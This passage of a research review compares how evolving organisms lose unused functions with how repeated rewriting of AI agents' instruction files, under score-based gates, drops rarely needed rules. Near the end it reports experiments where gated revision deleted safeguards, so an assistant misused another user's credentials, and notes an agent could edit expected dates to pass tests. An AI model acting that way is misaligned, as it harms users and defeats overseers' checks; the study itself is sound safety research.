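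Leiby and Marx also grew the strains at 30°C instead of the usual 37°C. Random changes to a protein often make it less stable, and unstable proteins hold their shape better in the cold. The high-mutation strains recovered in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost all growth on a food, compared with 6 of 23 for the ordinary strains. This hints at how the decay happened, because in the cases that recovered, the machinery for digesting the food was still there but damaged.

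One reason so many unused abilities improved is that some mutations that help cells take up glucose also help them take up other sugars. Some of the other foods were also still present, since *E. coli* excretes acetate and dead cells leak their contents, so selection may have continued to protect the ability to use them. Leiby and Marx found no support for their expectation that the bacteria would do worst on foods they process very differently from glucose.

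This does not rule out antagonistic pleiotropy for particular foods. Different populations may have adapted through different mutations with different side effects, and the only way to find out is to put each mutation separately into the ancestor. In *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) accepted much of the reassessment and concluded that both processes were at work. The early losses, including poorer growth at extreme temperatures, still look like side effects of adaptation, because there had been too little time for neutral decay. At the ancestor's mutation rate of about one per genome per thousand generations, a lineage would pick up about twenty neutral mutations in 20,000 generations, which is very few for a genome with thousands of genes.

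The dye plates measured respiration in still liquid as a convenient proxy for growth. The two are related, but the difference between them was enough to reverse the conclusion about why functions were lost. Text loss is a similarly imperfect proxy for functional loss.

### Antibiotic resistance in the same populations

The twelve populations encountered no antibiotics during the experiment, so they had no more use for resistance than for the ability to digest ribose. In *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (2019) tested one strain from each population at generations 2,000 and 50,000 against 15 drugs. They measured the lowest concentration of each drug that stopped each strain's growth. This concentration was lower than the ancestor's in 201 of 360 tests, the same in 114 and higher in 45.

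Here the evidence does point to antagonistic pleiotropy. On average the bacteria became almost twice as susceptible in the first 2,000 generations, and only another 36 percent more susceptible in the following 48,000. The six populations with a history of high mutation rates had lost no more resistance than the other six. Lamrabet and colleagues did not identify the mutations responsible, but they suspect genes that build the cell wall. Those genes changed repeatedly in the early generations, and several of the drugs attack the wall. If they are right, the resistance was a by-product of how the ancestor built its wall, and it weakened as the bacteria adapted their walls to life in the flask.

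So the same populations, over the same 50,000 generations, lost some unused functions mainly for one reason and others mainly for the other, depending on whether the function was linked to something that selection was changing.

Streptomycin was the exception among the drugs. Researchers had selected a forerunner of the ancestral strain for resistance to it in the 1960s, and all twelve populations kept that resistance at full strength for 50,000 generations, although it was useless to them. Mutations of this kind usually slow growth when the drug is absent, which favors their loss. However, the strain had acquired a second mutation before the experiment began, which compensated for the first and made a return to sensitivity harmful.

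### Cases where losing the function paid

Yeast gives the most direct evidence that functions can disappear because losing them is an advantage. Kvitek and Sherlock (2013), in *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks*, studied three populations kept for 448 generations in chemostats, vessels with a constant inflow of fresh medium. Yeast cells normally use signaling pathways, chains of proteins that sense their surroundings and make them grow when sugar is plentiful and stop when it runs out or conditions become dangerous. In a chemostat a little sugar always arrives, so a cell that stops growing gains nothing and is outgrown by the others.

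The researchers sequenced the populations about every 70 generations and found 117 mutations. Just over half of the mutations in repeatedly mutated genes were in three signaling pathways that control growth. Most of the mutations probably disrupted a protein, and those that cut a protein short were 7.6 times as common as expected by chance. One gene, *MTH1*, mutated 19 separate times. Neutral decay would not produce so many mutations in the same few pathways in so short a time.

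Kvitek and Sherlock then starved 18 of the evolved strains, and all of them died faster than ordinary yeast. Each strain had several mutations, so they also tested nine mutations one at a time. Four reduced survival during starvation, and earlier work had shown that mutations in three of those four genes were beneficial in the chemostat. This is the closest these experiments come to proof, because the same genetic change helped in one environment and did harm in the other.

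Spore formation is a more mixed case. When food runs out, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can form a dormant spore that withstands heat, drying and long starvation. *Genomic Signatures of Strain Selection and Enhancement in Bacillus atrophaeus var. globigii* explains why this ability should be a handicap in the laboratory. Making a spore takes a lot of energy, and a cell that has started cannot turn back. Mutants that start late or never start can use up the remaining food and outgrow the others, provided they are fed again before they starve.

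In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) tested this by moving cultures to fresh medium eleven times. Spore production had already fallen by the fourth transfer and continued to fall. The replicate cultures changed similarly in both behavior and genes, which suggests selection.

Heather Maughan, who helped develop the model of adaptive plasticity described earlier, had reached a different conclusion with colleagues in a much longer experiment. They grew *B. subtilis* in rich medium until some populations lost the ability to make spores, and reported in 2007 that neutral decay was enough to explain the loss in most of these. The two results are compatible if the disadvantage of having the ability depends on how often cells use it. A bacterium that starts forming a spore just before the next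 feeding misses those nutrients, whereas one that never starts only has to carry the genes. Loss is not inevitable even in rich medium. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* describes a strain of *B. subtilis* that adapted to such a medium and could still make spores, though less efficiently under some conditions.

The usual animal example is the blind cavefish, whose ancestors lived at the surface and could see. In 2015, Damian Moran and colleagues measured how much oxygen the eyes and the visual parts of the brain use in Mexican cavefish and their sighted relatives. They concluded that vision uses a substantial part of a fish's energy, especially when the fish is young. A fish without eyes should therefore have an advantage in a dark cave with little food. The measurement establishes that losing sight could be an advantage, but not that this advantage drove the loss, because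 mutations would have damaged the eyes even if they used no energy. An earlier genetic study by Richard Borowsky and Horst Wilkens found that some regions of the genome influence both eye size and body weight. This could reflect a direct trade-off or two neighboring genes that fish inherit together.

### How fast traits decay when selection is nearly absent

In a mutation accumulation experiment, researchers try to remove all selection by breeding each generation from a few individuals chosen at random. This is the closest biological counterpart to repeatedly rewriting an instruction file with no score or gate. When *E. coli* were kept on glucose, by contrast, selection remained strong on everything the cells still used.

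In *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) ran the first such experiment in a mammal with replicate lines. They bred 55 lines of mice for 21 generations by mating brothers with sisters. They also froze embryos descended from the same founding pair and revived them at generation 16 as a control group with few new mutations. Compared with the controls, body weight and tail length fell by 0.04 to 0.3 percent per generation. Litter size and the number of surviving offspring fell by about 0.2 percent per generation, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no decline.

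If the 0.2 percent estimate is right and the rate stayed constant, litter size would take about 350 generations to halve. Without the controls, the researchers would have missed the effect. Litters grew by 13.5 percent during the experiment, apparently because conditions improved, even though litters in the mutation lines were 3.6 percent smaller than those in the controls.

The rate of decline differs in other animals. Early work on fruit flies suggested that survival falls by at least 1 percent per generation, although critics doubted that the control flies had stayed the same. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, fitness fell by about 0.1 percent per generation relative to frozen controls. That decline nearly vanished when the experimenters kept the worms in populations of ten. Chebib and colleagues infer that most of the damage came from severe mutations, which selection can remove even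 in a tiny population. Very weak selection may therefore be enough to protect functions whose loss does serious harm every generation, but it does much less for a function that is not in use.

Organisms lose functions faster when their DNA repair is weakened. *Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution* reports on five worm lines with a suppressed repair gene. After 50 generations, the five lines averaged 31 offspring, compared with 464 for the control worms, and the worst line averaged two.

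### Digital organisms that kept functions they did not need

Avida, a software platform for experiments on evolution, can follow every mutation from its first appearance, which none of these experiments could do. Its organisms are small computer programs with genomes made of instructions. When an organism runs its genome, it produces a copy of itself with occasional random errors. Space is limited, so each new copy replaces another organism, and programs that copy themselves faster take over. Every instruction an organism runs uses a unit of processor time, but the experimenter can give extra time to organisms that perform certain calculations.

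Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, used nine functions that operate on strings of 0s and 1s. OR, for example, outputs a 1 wherever at least one of two strings has a 1. The most complex function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two strings have the same digit and needs at least 19 instructions. Ostrowski first evolved ten generalists in an environment that rewarded all nine functions. Each could perform six to nine of them, always including EQU. Each generalist then founded ten populations of up to 3,600 organisms, in which only EQU earned extra processor time.

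All hundred populations adapted, and most came to perform EQU tens or hundreds of times per lifetime instead of once. They also lost many of the functions that were no longer rewarded. Ostrowski traced the ancestry of the most common program in each population and measured the effect of every mutation that had permanently removed a function. Of 470 such mutations, 167 were beneficial, either because they saved time on useless calculations or because they improved EQU at another function's expense. The other 303, about two-thirds, were neutral or harmful. Losses were still beneficial more often than expected by chance, since 36 percent of the mutations that removed a function were beneficial, compared with 24 percent of those that left the functions in place.

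Only seven of the hundred populations lost every function except EQU. In the ten populations descended from one of the generalists, OR survived every time, although most of the other unrewarded functions disappeared. To find out why, Ostrowski replaced each instruction in this generalist's genome in turn with one that does nothing and noted which functions failed. EQU needed every instruction that OR needed, plus some others. A mutation that broke OR therefore broke EQU too, and the organisms carrying it lost the extra processor time that EQU earned and died out.

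To test whether the surviving functions had lasted only because mutations had not yet hit them, Ostrowski used another generalist, whose descendants had always kept both AND and OR. Ten new populations evolved from it with no reward for any function, and all ten lost every function, including EQU. The pattern also held across the ten generalists. A function's chances of surviving were highest when it shared all its instructions with EQU, and they fell steeply with each instruction that it alone depended on.

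The surviving functions often became more active as well. In one population, the most common program performed EQU 361 times per lifetime and OR 91 times, although its ancestor had performed each only once. An observer who did not know the experiment's rules might well have concluded that selection favored OR.

Sharing parts with another function protects a function well when it is merely unrewarded, but much less well when it is penalized. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, rewarded one function of a pair and took processor time away from organisms that performed the other, with a hundred populations in each environment. For most pairs, evolution could find programs that performed one function without the other. In some populations, AND persisted despite the penalty because selection for EQU also preserved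 it. EQU improved most in populations that separated the two.

Living cells share parts in the same way. Cooper points out that some of the reactions *E. coli* uses to digest other foods share intermediate products with the reactions that build new cells, which it needs whatever it eats. This may be one reason the populations grown on glucose kept so much of their ability to digest other foods.

Something similar might happen in an instruction file. If the month-end workaround and an everyday procedure relied on the same script, an edit that broke the script would make ordinary tasks fail, and a gate that tests those tasks would reject the edit. Putting the two in the same paragraph would offer less protection, because a rewriter can keep the everyday procedure and drop the workaround.

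### What goes quickly and what lasts

Unused functions that burden an organism tend to disappear before harmless ones, as population genetics predicts. Some populations of California ground squirrels have lived without venomous snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years. Rayner and colleagues report that these squirrels have lost much of their resistance to venom but still behave as if snakes were present, and are even wary of sticks that look like snakes. Venom resistance is probably a constant burden, whereas caution takes up time only when a squirrel meets something suspicious.

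Losing one part of a trait sometimes removes the selection pressure against the rest. In Hawaii, parasitic flies find male crickets by their song, and many males have lost the wing structures that make the sound. These males still move their wings as if singing, but the silent movements don't attract flies, so there is little selection against them.

Rayner and colleagues suggest that behaviors generally outlast physical traits but note that nobody has tested this quantitatively. A review of surviving behaviors also provides little evidence of how many have vanished. The experiments are better evidence that persistence is common, because the researchers chose the populations before they knew the outcome. For instance, 93 of the 100 digital populations retained at least one function that brought them no reward.

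The number of generations alone is a poor predictor of whether an unused function will persist. Yeast began to lose its signaling within a few hundred generations, while *E. coli* kept its streptomycin resistance through 50,000. Some birds still throw foreign eggs out of their nests up to three million years after cuckoos last laid eggs in their ancestors' nests.

A behavior that survives may not work as well as it did. In the 18th century, people brought African village weavers to the island of Hispaniola, where no cuckoos laid eggs in their nests. The weavers' own eggs gradually lost the distinctive markings that had helped the birds spot foreign ones. When cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, arrived in the 1970s, the weavers still rejected foreign eggs but were worse at recognizing them.

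## When a test score can protect a rarely used rule

A gate that keeps the higher-scoring version of an instruction file is a form of selection. Whether it protects a rarely used rule depends on how much the rule adds to the score and how much the score varies by chance. Most of the quantities from population genetics have counterparts here.

| Population genetics | Instruction file |
|---|---|
| A gene or function | A rule, fact or procedure |
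| Harmful mutation, at rate U | A revision that omits or garbles the rule |
| Fitness | The score that the gate compares |
| Share of generations that need the function, f | Share of tasks that need the rule |
| Benefit when needed, b | Rise in the success rate on those tasks |
| Cost of carrying it, c | Harm to other tasks from the extra text, plus any penalty on length |
| Population size, N | Number of validation tasks, n |

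Chance matters less in a larger population, just as it matters less with more validation tasks, but the two effects scale differently. In a population of size N, genetic drift outweighs any advantage smaller than about 1/N. A gate compares two versions of the instructions only once, and the error in that comparison shrinks with the square root of the number of validation tasks. If a rule adds half as much to the score, protecting it therefore usually takes four times as many tasks, rather than the twice as many that the 1/N threshold would suggest.

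### Where the comparison fails

Unlike mutations, a rewriter's omissions depend on how it interprets the text. The probability of omission therefore differs from rule to rule, and biology has no method for estimating it.

A single revision can drop a dozen rules and improve three others, whereas a mutation usually damages one gene. The gate has to accept or reject the whole revision, so it can accept a bad omission along with a good change. Similarly, the ribose deletion in Cooper's bacteria spread partly alongside better mutations.

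When a gate rejects a revision, the old file also remains unchanged. In a population, every new generation risks fresh mutations, so a function lasts only if f·b − c exceeds U. A gate that measured success without error would keep any rule for which f·b exceeds c, however many revisions dropped it. Errors in the gate's measurement are therefore the main danger to a rule worth keeping. Even if a bad revision gets through, someone who notices the loss can restore the old text from the version history.

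Finally, most agents have only one current instruction file, so a single accepted revision can remove a rule entirely. A population of a million cells, by contrast, loses a function only when the last working copy disappears. Optimizers such as GEPA keep a pool of candidates during the search, which gives a rule some protection, but they return only one candidate at the end.

### A rule worth half a point

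Suppose the month-end workaround matters in 1 percent of tasks and raises the agent's success rate on those tasks from 20 to 70 percent. The agent succeeds on 70 percent of all other tasks with or without it. Its overall success rate is 70 percent with the workaround and 69.5 percent without it.

Suppose also that the gate runs each version once on its own random sample of 100 tasks, keeps the version with the higher score and settles ties by a coin toss. About 37 percent of such samples contain no month-end task at all, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is 0.37. The other tasks also add a lot of noise. Each score has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3/100, and the difference between two scores has twice that variance, so its standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. Because the rule adds only half a point to the expected score, the gate keeps the version without the rule about 47 percent of the time.

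*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) gives a general formula. If a revision changes the true success rate by g, and the difference in score between the two versions on a single task has standard deviation σ, a gate that keeps the higher-scoring version after n tasks accepts the revision with probability of about Φ(g√n/σ). Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Here g is −0.005 and σ is about 0.65, so the result is again 47 percent.

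To detect the loss in 80 percent of cases, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an experimenter would need roughly

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.695 × 0.305)/0.005² ≈ 100,000 tasks per version.

If every test task is a month-end export, the difference to detect is 50 points, and the same formula gives about 10 tasks per version. An evaluator who knows which rule is at risk can therefore check it with few tasks, but one who samples ordinary work will almost certainly miss the loss.

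Suppose the rewriter omits the rule in 5 percent of its revisions, those revisions are otherwise neither better nor worse, and nobody puts the rule back. The rule then disappears in 0.05 × 0.47, or 2.35 percent, of revisions. It has about a 62 percent chance of lasting through 20 revisions and about a 9 percent chance of lasting through 100, compared with 36 percent and less than 1 percent without a gate. Nearly all of this protection comes from rejecting half of all revisions, since a gate that accepted revisions at random half the time, regardless of score, would give 60 and 8 percent.

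The rule is more likely to be lost if the revision that drops it also improves success on other tasks. If that improvement adds two points to overall success, the net gain is 1.5 points, and the gate accepts the revision 59 percent of the time. With a very large validation set, the gate would nearly always accept it. Dropping many rare rules at once is easier to detect. A revision that removes ten such rules lowers success by five points, and the gate accepts it only 22 percent of the time.

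Real validation sets are often smaller than 100 tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an optimizer that chose its best candidate using 24 tasks. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports two prompts that each solved 16 of 24 development examples but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples. A set of 24 is too small to reliably detect even that difference, which is more than sixteen times the difference in the worked example.

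An experiment in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) also suggests that the benefit of a gate may not come from blocking bad revisions. Checking a single new prompt against the old one gave no significant improvement over accepting every new prompt. Choosing among five new prompts did help, apparently because it gave the optimizer more chances to find a good one. The experiment covered only one task and one configuration.

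### Comparing versions on the same tasks

A gate can reduce the noise by running both versions on the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier sample. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts a win when the new version solves a task that the old one failed, a regression when it fails a task that the old one solved, and a tie otherwise. Ties give no information about which version is better. At the 5 percent level, five wins and three regressions are not enough to accept the new version, but eight wins and no regressions are.

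The benefit of pairing depends on how many unrelated answers change between versions. In the ideal case, removing the workaround changes only some month-end answers and improves none of them, so the version without it cannot score higher. With 100 tasks, that version ties 61 percent of the time and scores lower otherwise, so a gate that rejects ties always keeps the workaround.

In practice, rewording one instruction changes many other answers. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite short instructions for classification and math tasks. The variance of the difference between two versions was about 0.03 to 0.2 per task. The middle rows of this table apply those values to the worked example.

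| Comparison | Standard error with 100 tasks | Chance that the version without the rule wins | Tasks needed to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of ordinary tasks | 6.5 points | 47% | 100,000 per version |
| Same tasks, variance 0.2 | 4.5 points | 46% | 49,000 |
| Same tasks, variance 0.03 | 1.7 points | 39% | 7,400 |
| Same tasks, only month-end answers change | 0.7 points | 0%, with 61% ties | 1,300 |
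| Month-end tasks only, separate samples | 6.1 points | Almost 0% | 10 per version |

A significance test also helps, because a new version must score significantly better than the old one to replace it. A revision with no real advantage passes a test at the 5 percent level at most 5 percent of the time. In the worked example, the rule would then disappear in at most 0.25 percent of revisions and would have at least a 78 percent chance of surviving 100 of them.

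The test that protects rare rules also rejects real but modest improvements. In a simulation by So and colleagues with 40 tasks per decision, a significance test accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points only 8 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a simple gate that kept the higher-scoring version. *PACE* (2026) reports a more favorable tradeoff. In one of its experiments, the simple gate gained 18 points, but 17 percent of the changes it accepted were harmful. A test that stops as soon as the evidence is conclusive gained 14 points and accepted no harmful changes. Hu and Tang, however, found that a fixed significance test gave up 7 to 12 points of improvement on a question-classification task. A team that wants its agent to improve quickly therefore has a reason to avoid the kind of gate that best protects rare rules.

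### Scoring each kind of task separately

Neither pairing nor a larger sample can protect a rule if the gate compares only averages and the revision improves the average. Wang and colleagues studied agents that edit their own skill documents, with a gate that keeps any edit that raises the average score. Depending on the model and benchmark, the accepted edits broke between 2.5 and 42.8 percent of the tasks the agent could already solve.

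A gate can instead require that the success rate in each category of task not fall too far. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that the protection depends on which version the gate uses for comparison. If it allows a drop of up to 5 percentage points from the current version, each revision can lose another 5 points, so ten accepted revisions could cut a category's success rate from 100 percent to 50 percent. If the gate always compares with the original version, the total drop stays within 5 points plus measurement error, however many revisions it accepts.

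Hamm and Zhang tested this with a small Qwen model that revised one prompt for six kinds of math problem. Without a category check, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs, although the average rose each time. In one run the average rose from 39 to 61 percent while success on geometry fell from 29 to 8 percent. No such loss occurred in 30 runs that compared each category with its original or best level. These checks reduced the average gain from 44 points to between 34 and 37.

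Later revisions had repaired the damage by the end of every run. Each category made up a sixth of the tasks, so the rewriter kept receiving examples of failures in the affected category. A month-end task would seldom appear in that feedback, so a similar recovery is much less likely. A category check also needs a category for month-end tasks and enough examples to measure performance on them, and a team will create that category only if it already knows those tasks matter.

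### Why adding tasks can weaken the signal

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain why some tasks make it easy to tell good prompts from bad ones while others make it nearly impossible. They train one language model to write system prompts for another, using the second model's success rate as the reward. Suppose the first model writes N prompts, and the second answers each of K tasks M times under every prompt. Let pₙₖ be the true success rate of prompt n on task k, pₙ the prompt's average over all tasks, and p̄ the average over all prompts. The expected variance of the measured scores is

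(N − 1)/N² × Σₙ [(1/K) × Σₖ pₙₖ(1 − pₙₖ)/(KM)] + (1/N) × Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)².

The first term is noise, since the model may answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. It shrinks as the total number of answers, K × M, grows. The second term is the signal, the true differences between prompts, which repeated attempts do not change.

The worked example has two prompts, one with the workaround and one without. If the test has 100 tasks, one of them a month-end export, with one answer per task, the noise term is about 0.001 and the signal term about 0.000006, so the noise is about 170 times as large as the signal. If all 100 answers are to month-end tasks, the signal is nearly 70 times as large as the noise.

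Gao and colleagues compared IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about the form of its answer, with AIME, a mathematics competition. Different system prompts produced clearly different scores on IFBench, but on AIME the variation between repeated answers was larger than the differences between prompts. With a small Qwen model, training raised accuracy from 35.0 to 39.5 percent on IFBench, but only from 47.0 to 47.2 percent on AIME. GEPA also improved the IFBench score but not the AIME score.

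When Gao and colleagues added questions, the differences between prompts shrank on both benchmarks, because a prompt that helps with one question may hurt on another. Suppose prompt A solves one question 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 60 points on each question, but their averages are equal. On AIME, the differences shrank faster than the noise. On IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help with most questions, the ratio of differences to noise held steady when the number of answers per question stayed the same.

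For a rare rule, the effect of enlarging the test set depends on which tasks the evaluator adds. If the set contains one month-end task and the evaluator adds only everyday tasks, doubling the set halves the ratio of signal to noise. Keeping the ratio constant would take twice as many answers per task, or four times as many in total. If the share of month-end tasks stays the same as the set grows, the signal is unchanged and the noise falls.

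Gao and colleagues' remedy is to train on only the few questions where candidate prompts differ most. Training on two questions from the 2024 AIME raised accuracy on the 2025 competition from 47.0 to 54.0 percent, and on the 2026 competition from 54.4 to 62.2 percent. The choice of questions mattered, since training on a different pair added only about 3 points in each year. The approach did worse on IFBench, where training on all 64 questions gave the best result.

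This method probably leaves most specialized content unprotected, although Gao and colleagues did not test that. If neither of the two training tasks needs a rule, f is zero during training, and a prompt that drops the rule earns the same reward. The month-end task might be one of the two, because prompts with and without the workaround would score very differently on it. Even then, any rule that matters only elsewhere in the file would have no protection.

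### Content that can come back

In the example so far, a deleted rule never returns. That assumption is reasonable for the workaround but wrong for rules the rewriter can re-derive. A rewriter can add "Run the test suite before every commit" to almost any coding agent's file without being told, because such advice is common in its training data.

If a rule disappears in a share d of revisions while it is present and returns in a share r while it is absent, then over many revisions it is present r/(r + d) of the time. Even if the gate protected the testing rule no better than the workaround, so that d is 2.35 percent, a return rate of 10 percent would keep the testing rule in the file 81 percent of the time. The workaround's return rate is close to zero, so in the long run it is almost never present. If the gate is mostly noise, the file should therefore drift toward what the model would have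 written anyway, even if the rewriter omits both kinds of rule equally often.

For the same reason, content that an agent can re-derive often adds little to the score. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without project instruction files. Files written by language models slightly lowered the success rate and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither effect was statistically significant. The paper recommends including only instructions that add to what the codebase already contains. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise found no measurable gain in correctness from general style guides and architectural notes in three Python projects, although it could not rule out effects smaller than about 10 to 15 points. A gate that allows such text to be deleted may therefore be working correctly.

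### When removing the rule raises the score

Some optimizers penalize length to save tokens. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025), for example, combines prompts in an evolutionary search and subtracts a length penalty from each score. The penalty adds to c, and removing a rule raises the score once f falls below c/b.

Suppose the penalty is 0.02 points per token and the workaround takes 30 tokens, so c is 0.6 points. If b is 50 points, the threshold is 1.2 percent. The workaround matters in only 1 percent of tasks, so removing it raises the penalized score by 0.1 points. A rule that matters in every task would be worth keeping if it raised success by more than 0.6 points.

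Near this threshold, the penalty has little effect on a noisy gate. With separate samples of 100 tasks, it raises the win rate of the version without the rule from 47 percent to about 51 percent. A more accurate gate removes the rule more reliably, because the penalty gives removal a real advantage.

In the ideal paired comparison, even a tiny length penalty turns the 61 percent of ties into wins for the shorter version. A rule that breaks ties in favor of shorter prompts has the same effect. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer that has such a rule and uses 30 validation examples. With that few examples, removing the workaround would produce a tie 86 percent of the time under the same ideal conditions.

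*Promptomatix* (2025) reports how length penalties of different strengths affected 30 short prompts. Without a penalty, optimization increased average length from 11 to 29 and the score from 84.8 to 89.1. A mild penalty reduced the length to 16.5 with almost no effect on the score. The strongest penalty removed all the added text and all of the improvement. The mild penalty may have removed only padding, but the average score over ordinary tasks could also barely change if the penalty removed a rule that matters in one task in a hundred.

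A limit on prompt length carries the same risk. Liu and colleagues ran GEPA with a cap that kept prompts close to their original length. The prompts became 38 percent shorter and average accuracy over seven benchmarks did not change, but accuracy on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, fell from 44.0 to 39.8 percent. They conclude that the cap made GEPA discard rules indiscriminately. The evidence is weak, because they ran the capped version only once and accuracy on another benchmark rose by 2.4 points.

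Some methods penalize specialized content more directly. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discourages prompts that are both long and made up of narrow rules, on the grounds that such rules often fit only the training examples. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning problem by up to 11.8 points over one established optimizer. But the workaround is also a narrow rule, and a penalty on narrowness cannot by itself distinguish a hard-won exception from an accidental one.

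In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) optimized prompts for detecting hate speech and penalized text to which a language model assigns low probability. Optimizing for accuracy alone produced a long question that defined hate speech in terms of race, religion, intent to cause harm and other characteristics. Adding the penalty produced "Is this hate speech?" The short prompt made more errors than the long one in training (13.1 percent against 8.7) but fewer on new examples (11.2 percent against 14.1). The definition was unnecessary because the model had already learned what hate speech was. It has not learned a company's billing quirks, so it assigns low probability to a sentence about them. A penalty of this kind should therefore fall most heavily on local facts, though Madras and colleagues did not test any.

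The optimizer in *CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) returns a range of prompts, from short and cheap to long and accurate, and lets the user choose among them rather than fixing the penalty in advance. The user can choose a more detailed prompt, but if the validation tasks never needed the workaround, including it will not raise a prompt's measured accuracy.

### Lucky winners on a reused validation set

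Optimizers usually score many candidates on the same validation set and keep the best. The winner is likely to have benefited from chance, so its score tends to overstate its quality, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose 16 candidates all have a true success rate of 69.5 percent and none contains the workaround. On 100 tasks, chance typically moves each score by about 4.6 points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the 16 scores will on average be about 8 points too high. Candidates that share most of their text also share some of these errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller in practice.

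Hu and Tang measured this overstatement by comparing each final score with accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. After up to 20 rounds of revision on the same 16 validation tasks, the score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points too high. In a separate test on question classification, GEPA's score on 16 validation tasks rose 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. On grade-school math, the score rose 6.2 points even though the new prompt was slightly worse than the original.

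Once a version with a lucky score is in place, a better one may fail to replace it. In the example, a revision that restores the workaround has a true success rate of 70 percent but must beat a score of nearly 78. Its chance of doing so is about 5 percent if its errors are independent of the winner's. An inflated score can equally protect the workaround if the lucky version contains it. Hu and Tang found signs of such a lock-in effect but could not establish how much it mattered. In the one setting where they drew new validation tasks for every round, the final result was no better.

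Reusing the same tasks in every round also makes a rare rule's survival depend on a single draw of tasks. With 100 tasks, there is a 37 percent chance that the set contains no month-end export, in which case no comparison in the run will provide evidence for the workaround. Drawing new tasks each round would give another chance to include one. Alternatively, an evaluator can deliberately include a few month-end tasks in a fixed set, which makes that evidence available to the gate in every round.

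### Harm that the score does not measure

The workaround prohibits editing the expected dates. If the score records only whether the export's test passes, an agent can raise its score by editing those dates to make the test pass. The prohibition's measured benefit is then zero or negative, and no number of validation tasks will protect it.

So and colleagues studied prohibitions of this kind in an assistant whose notes contained another user's login credentials. Four written safeguards, such as a label naming each credential's owner, were meant to stop the assistant from using them. In each round, the experimenters proposed deleting one safeguard, and a gate compared success on 40 tasks with and without it. The deletions hardly affected success, so chance decided most outcomes. A gate that kept whichever version scored higher accepted 48 percent of the deletions, and five of its six runs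 ended with the assistant misusing credentials at more than the permitted rate. A gate that used a paired significance test accepted 4 percent, and none of its six runs ended above that rate.

The significance test did much worse in a second environment, where an agent had three steps to clear old entries from a simulated service. Safeguards such as asking the owner before deleting used up some of those steps. One model completed 30 percent of its ordinary tasks with all four safeguards in place and 100 percent without them. Removing safeguards raised the score, so the test accepted many of the removals. When So and colleagues made asking the owner lower the success rate by 15 points, a test on 20 tasks preserved protection in all six runs. A test on 40 tasks lost it in all six, because the extra data made the test better at detecting that the safeguard lowered the score.

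Measuring harm helps, but overlapping safeguards can hide a loss. In the credentials experiment, So and colleagues also tried a gate that rejected a deletion if it led to new misuse on any task in the batch. The gate detected new harm in 14 of 18 deletions that left the assistant unprotected, but in only 2 of 29 where another safeguard still worked. Some of the resulting files were safe with the model used during revision but not with a weaker one. Among files that still appeared safe with the original model, the weaker model misused credentials in 30 percent of runs with files from gates without a significance test, compared with 0.4 percent with files from the significance test.

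## Repeated rewriting with no selection at all

When a system accepts every revision, what stays in the file depends on the rewriter's habits. Researchers can observe those habits by having a language model rewrite its own output repeatedly and accepting every result. Most of these experiments used programs, news stories, user requests or short notes rather than instruction files, so they are indirect evidence about how instruction files change.

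### Program mutations that always succeed

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a language model mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid. At each of 300 steps, the model received the current program and a list of permitted commands, and wrote one variant. Software checked only that the variant was valid, and every valid variant replaced its parent. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, giving 150 chains.

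The researchers counted both distinct programs and distinct structures. To get a program's structure, they replaced each action, direction, sensor test and logical operator with a placeholder, so two programs that differ only in turning left or right have the same structure. In 87 percent of the chains, over 93 percent of mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared. The median chain contained about ten structures. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

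The programming language allowed far more variety than this. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of a program with randomly generated code, produced about 270 programs and 143 structures per chain. One of the 50 wordings, "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications", nearly matched it, with an average of 269 programs and 140 structures over 30 repeated chains. Chains that asked for "a small mutation" averaged 52 programs but only 1.7 structures. Wordings that meant nearly the same thing often gave very different results.

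Gurkan and colleagues also compared seven model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. They ran each configuration only once per prompt, so the ranking is tentative.

The 301 programs in a chain of 300 mutations must include the starting program, so a count of one structure means that the model kept the structure it was given throughout. Low variety can also occur when a model replaces what it receives with a few structures it tends to produce, and only that would threaten specialized content. The experiment measured only the form of the programs, so whether they became more or less useful is unknown.

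### What disappears when models retell a text

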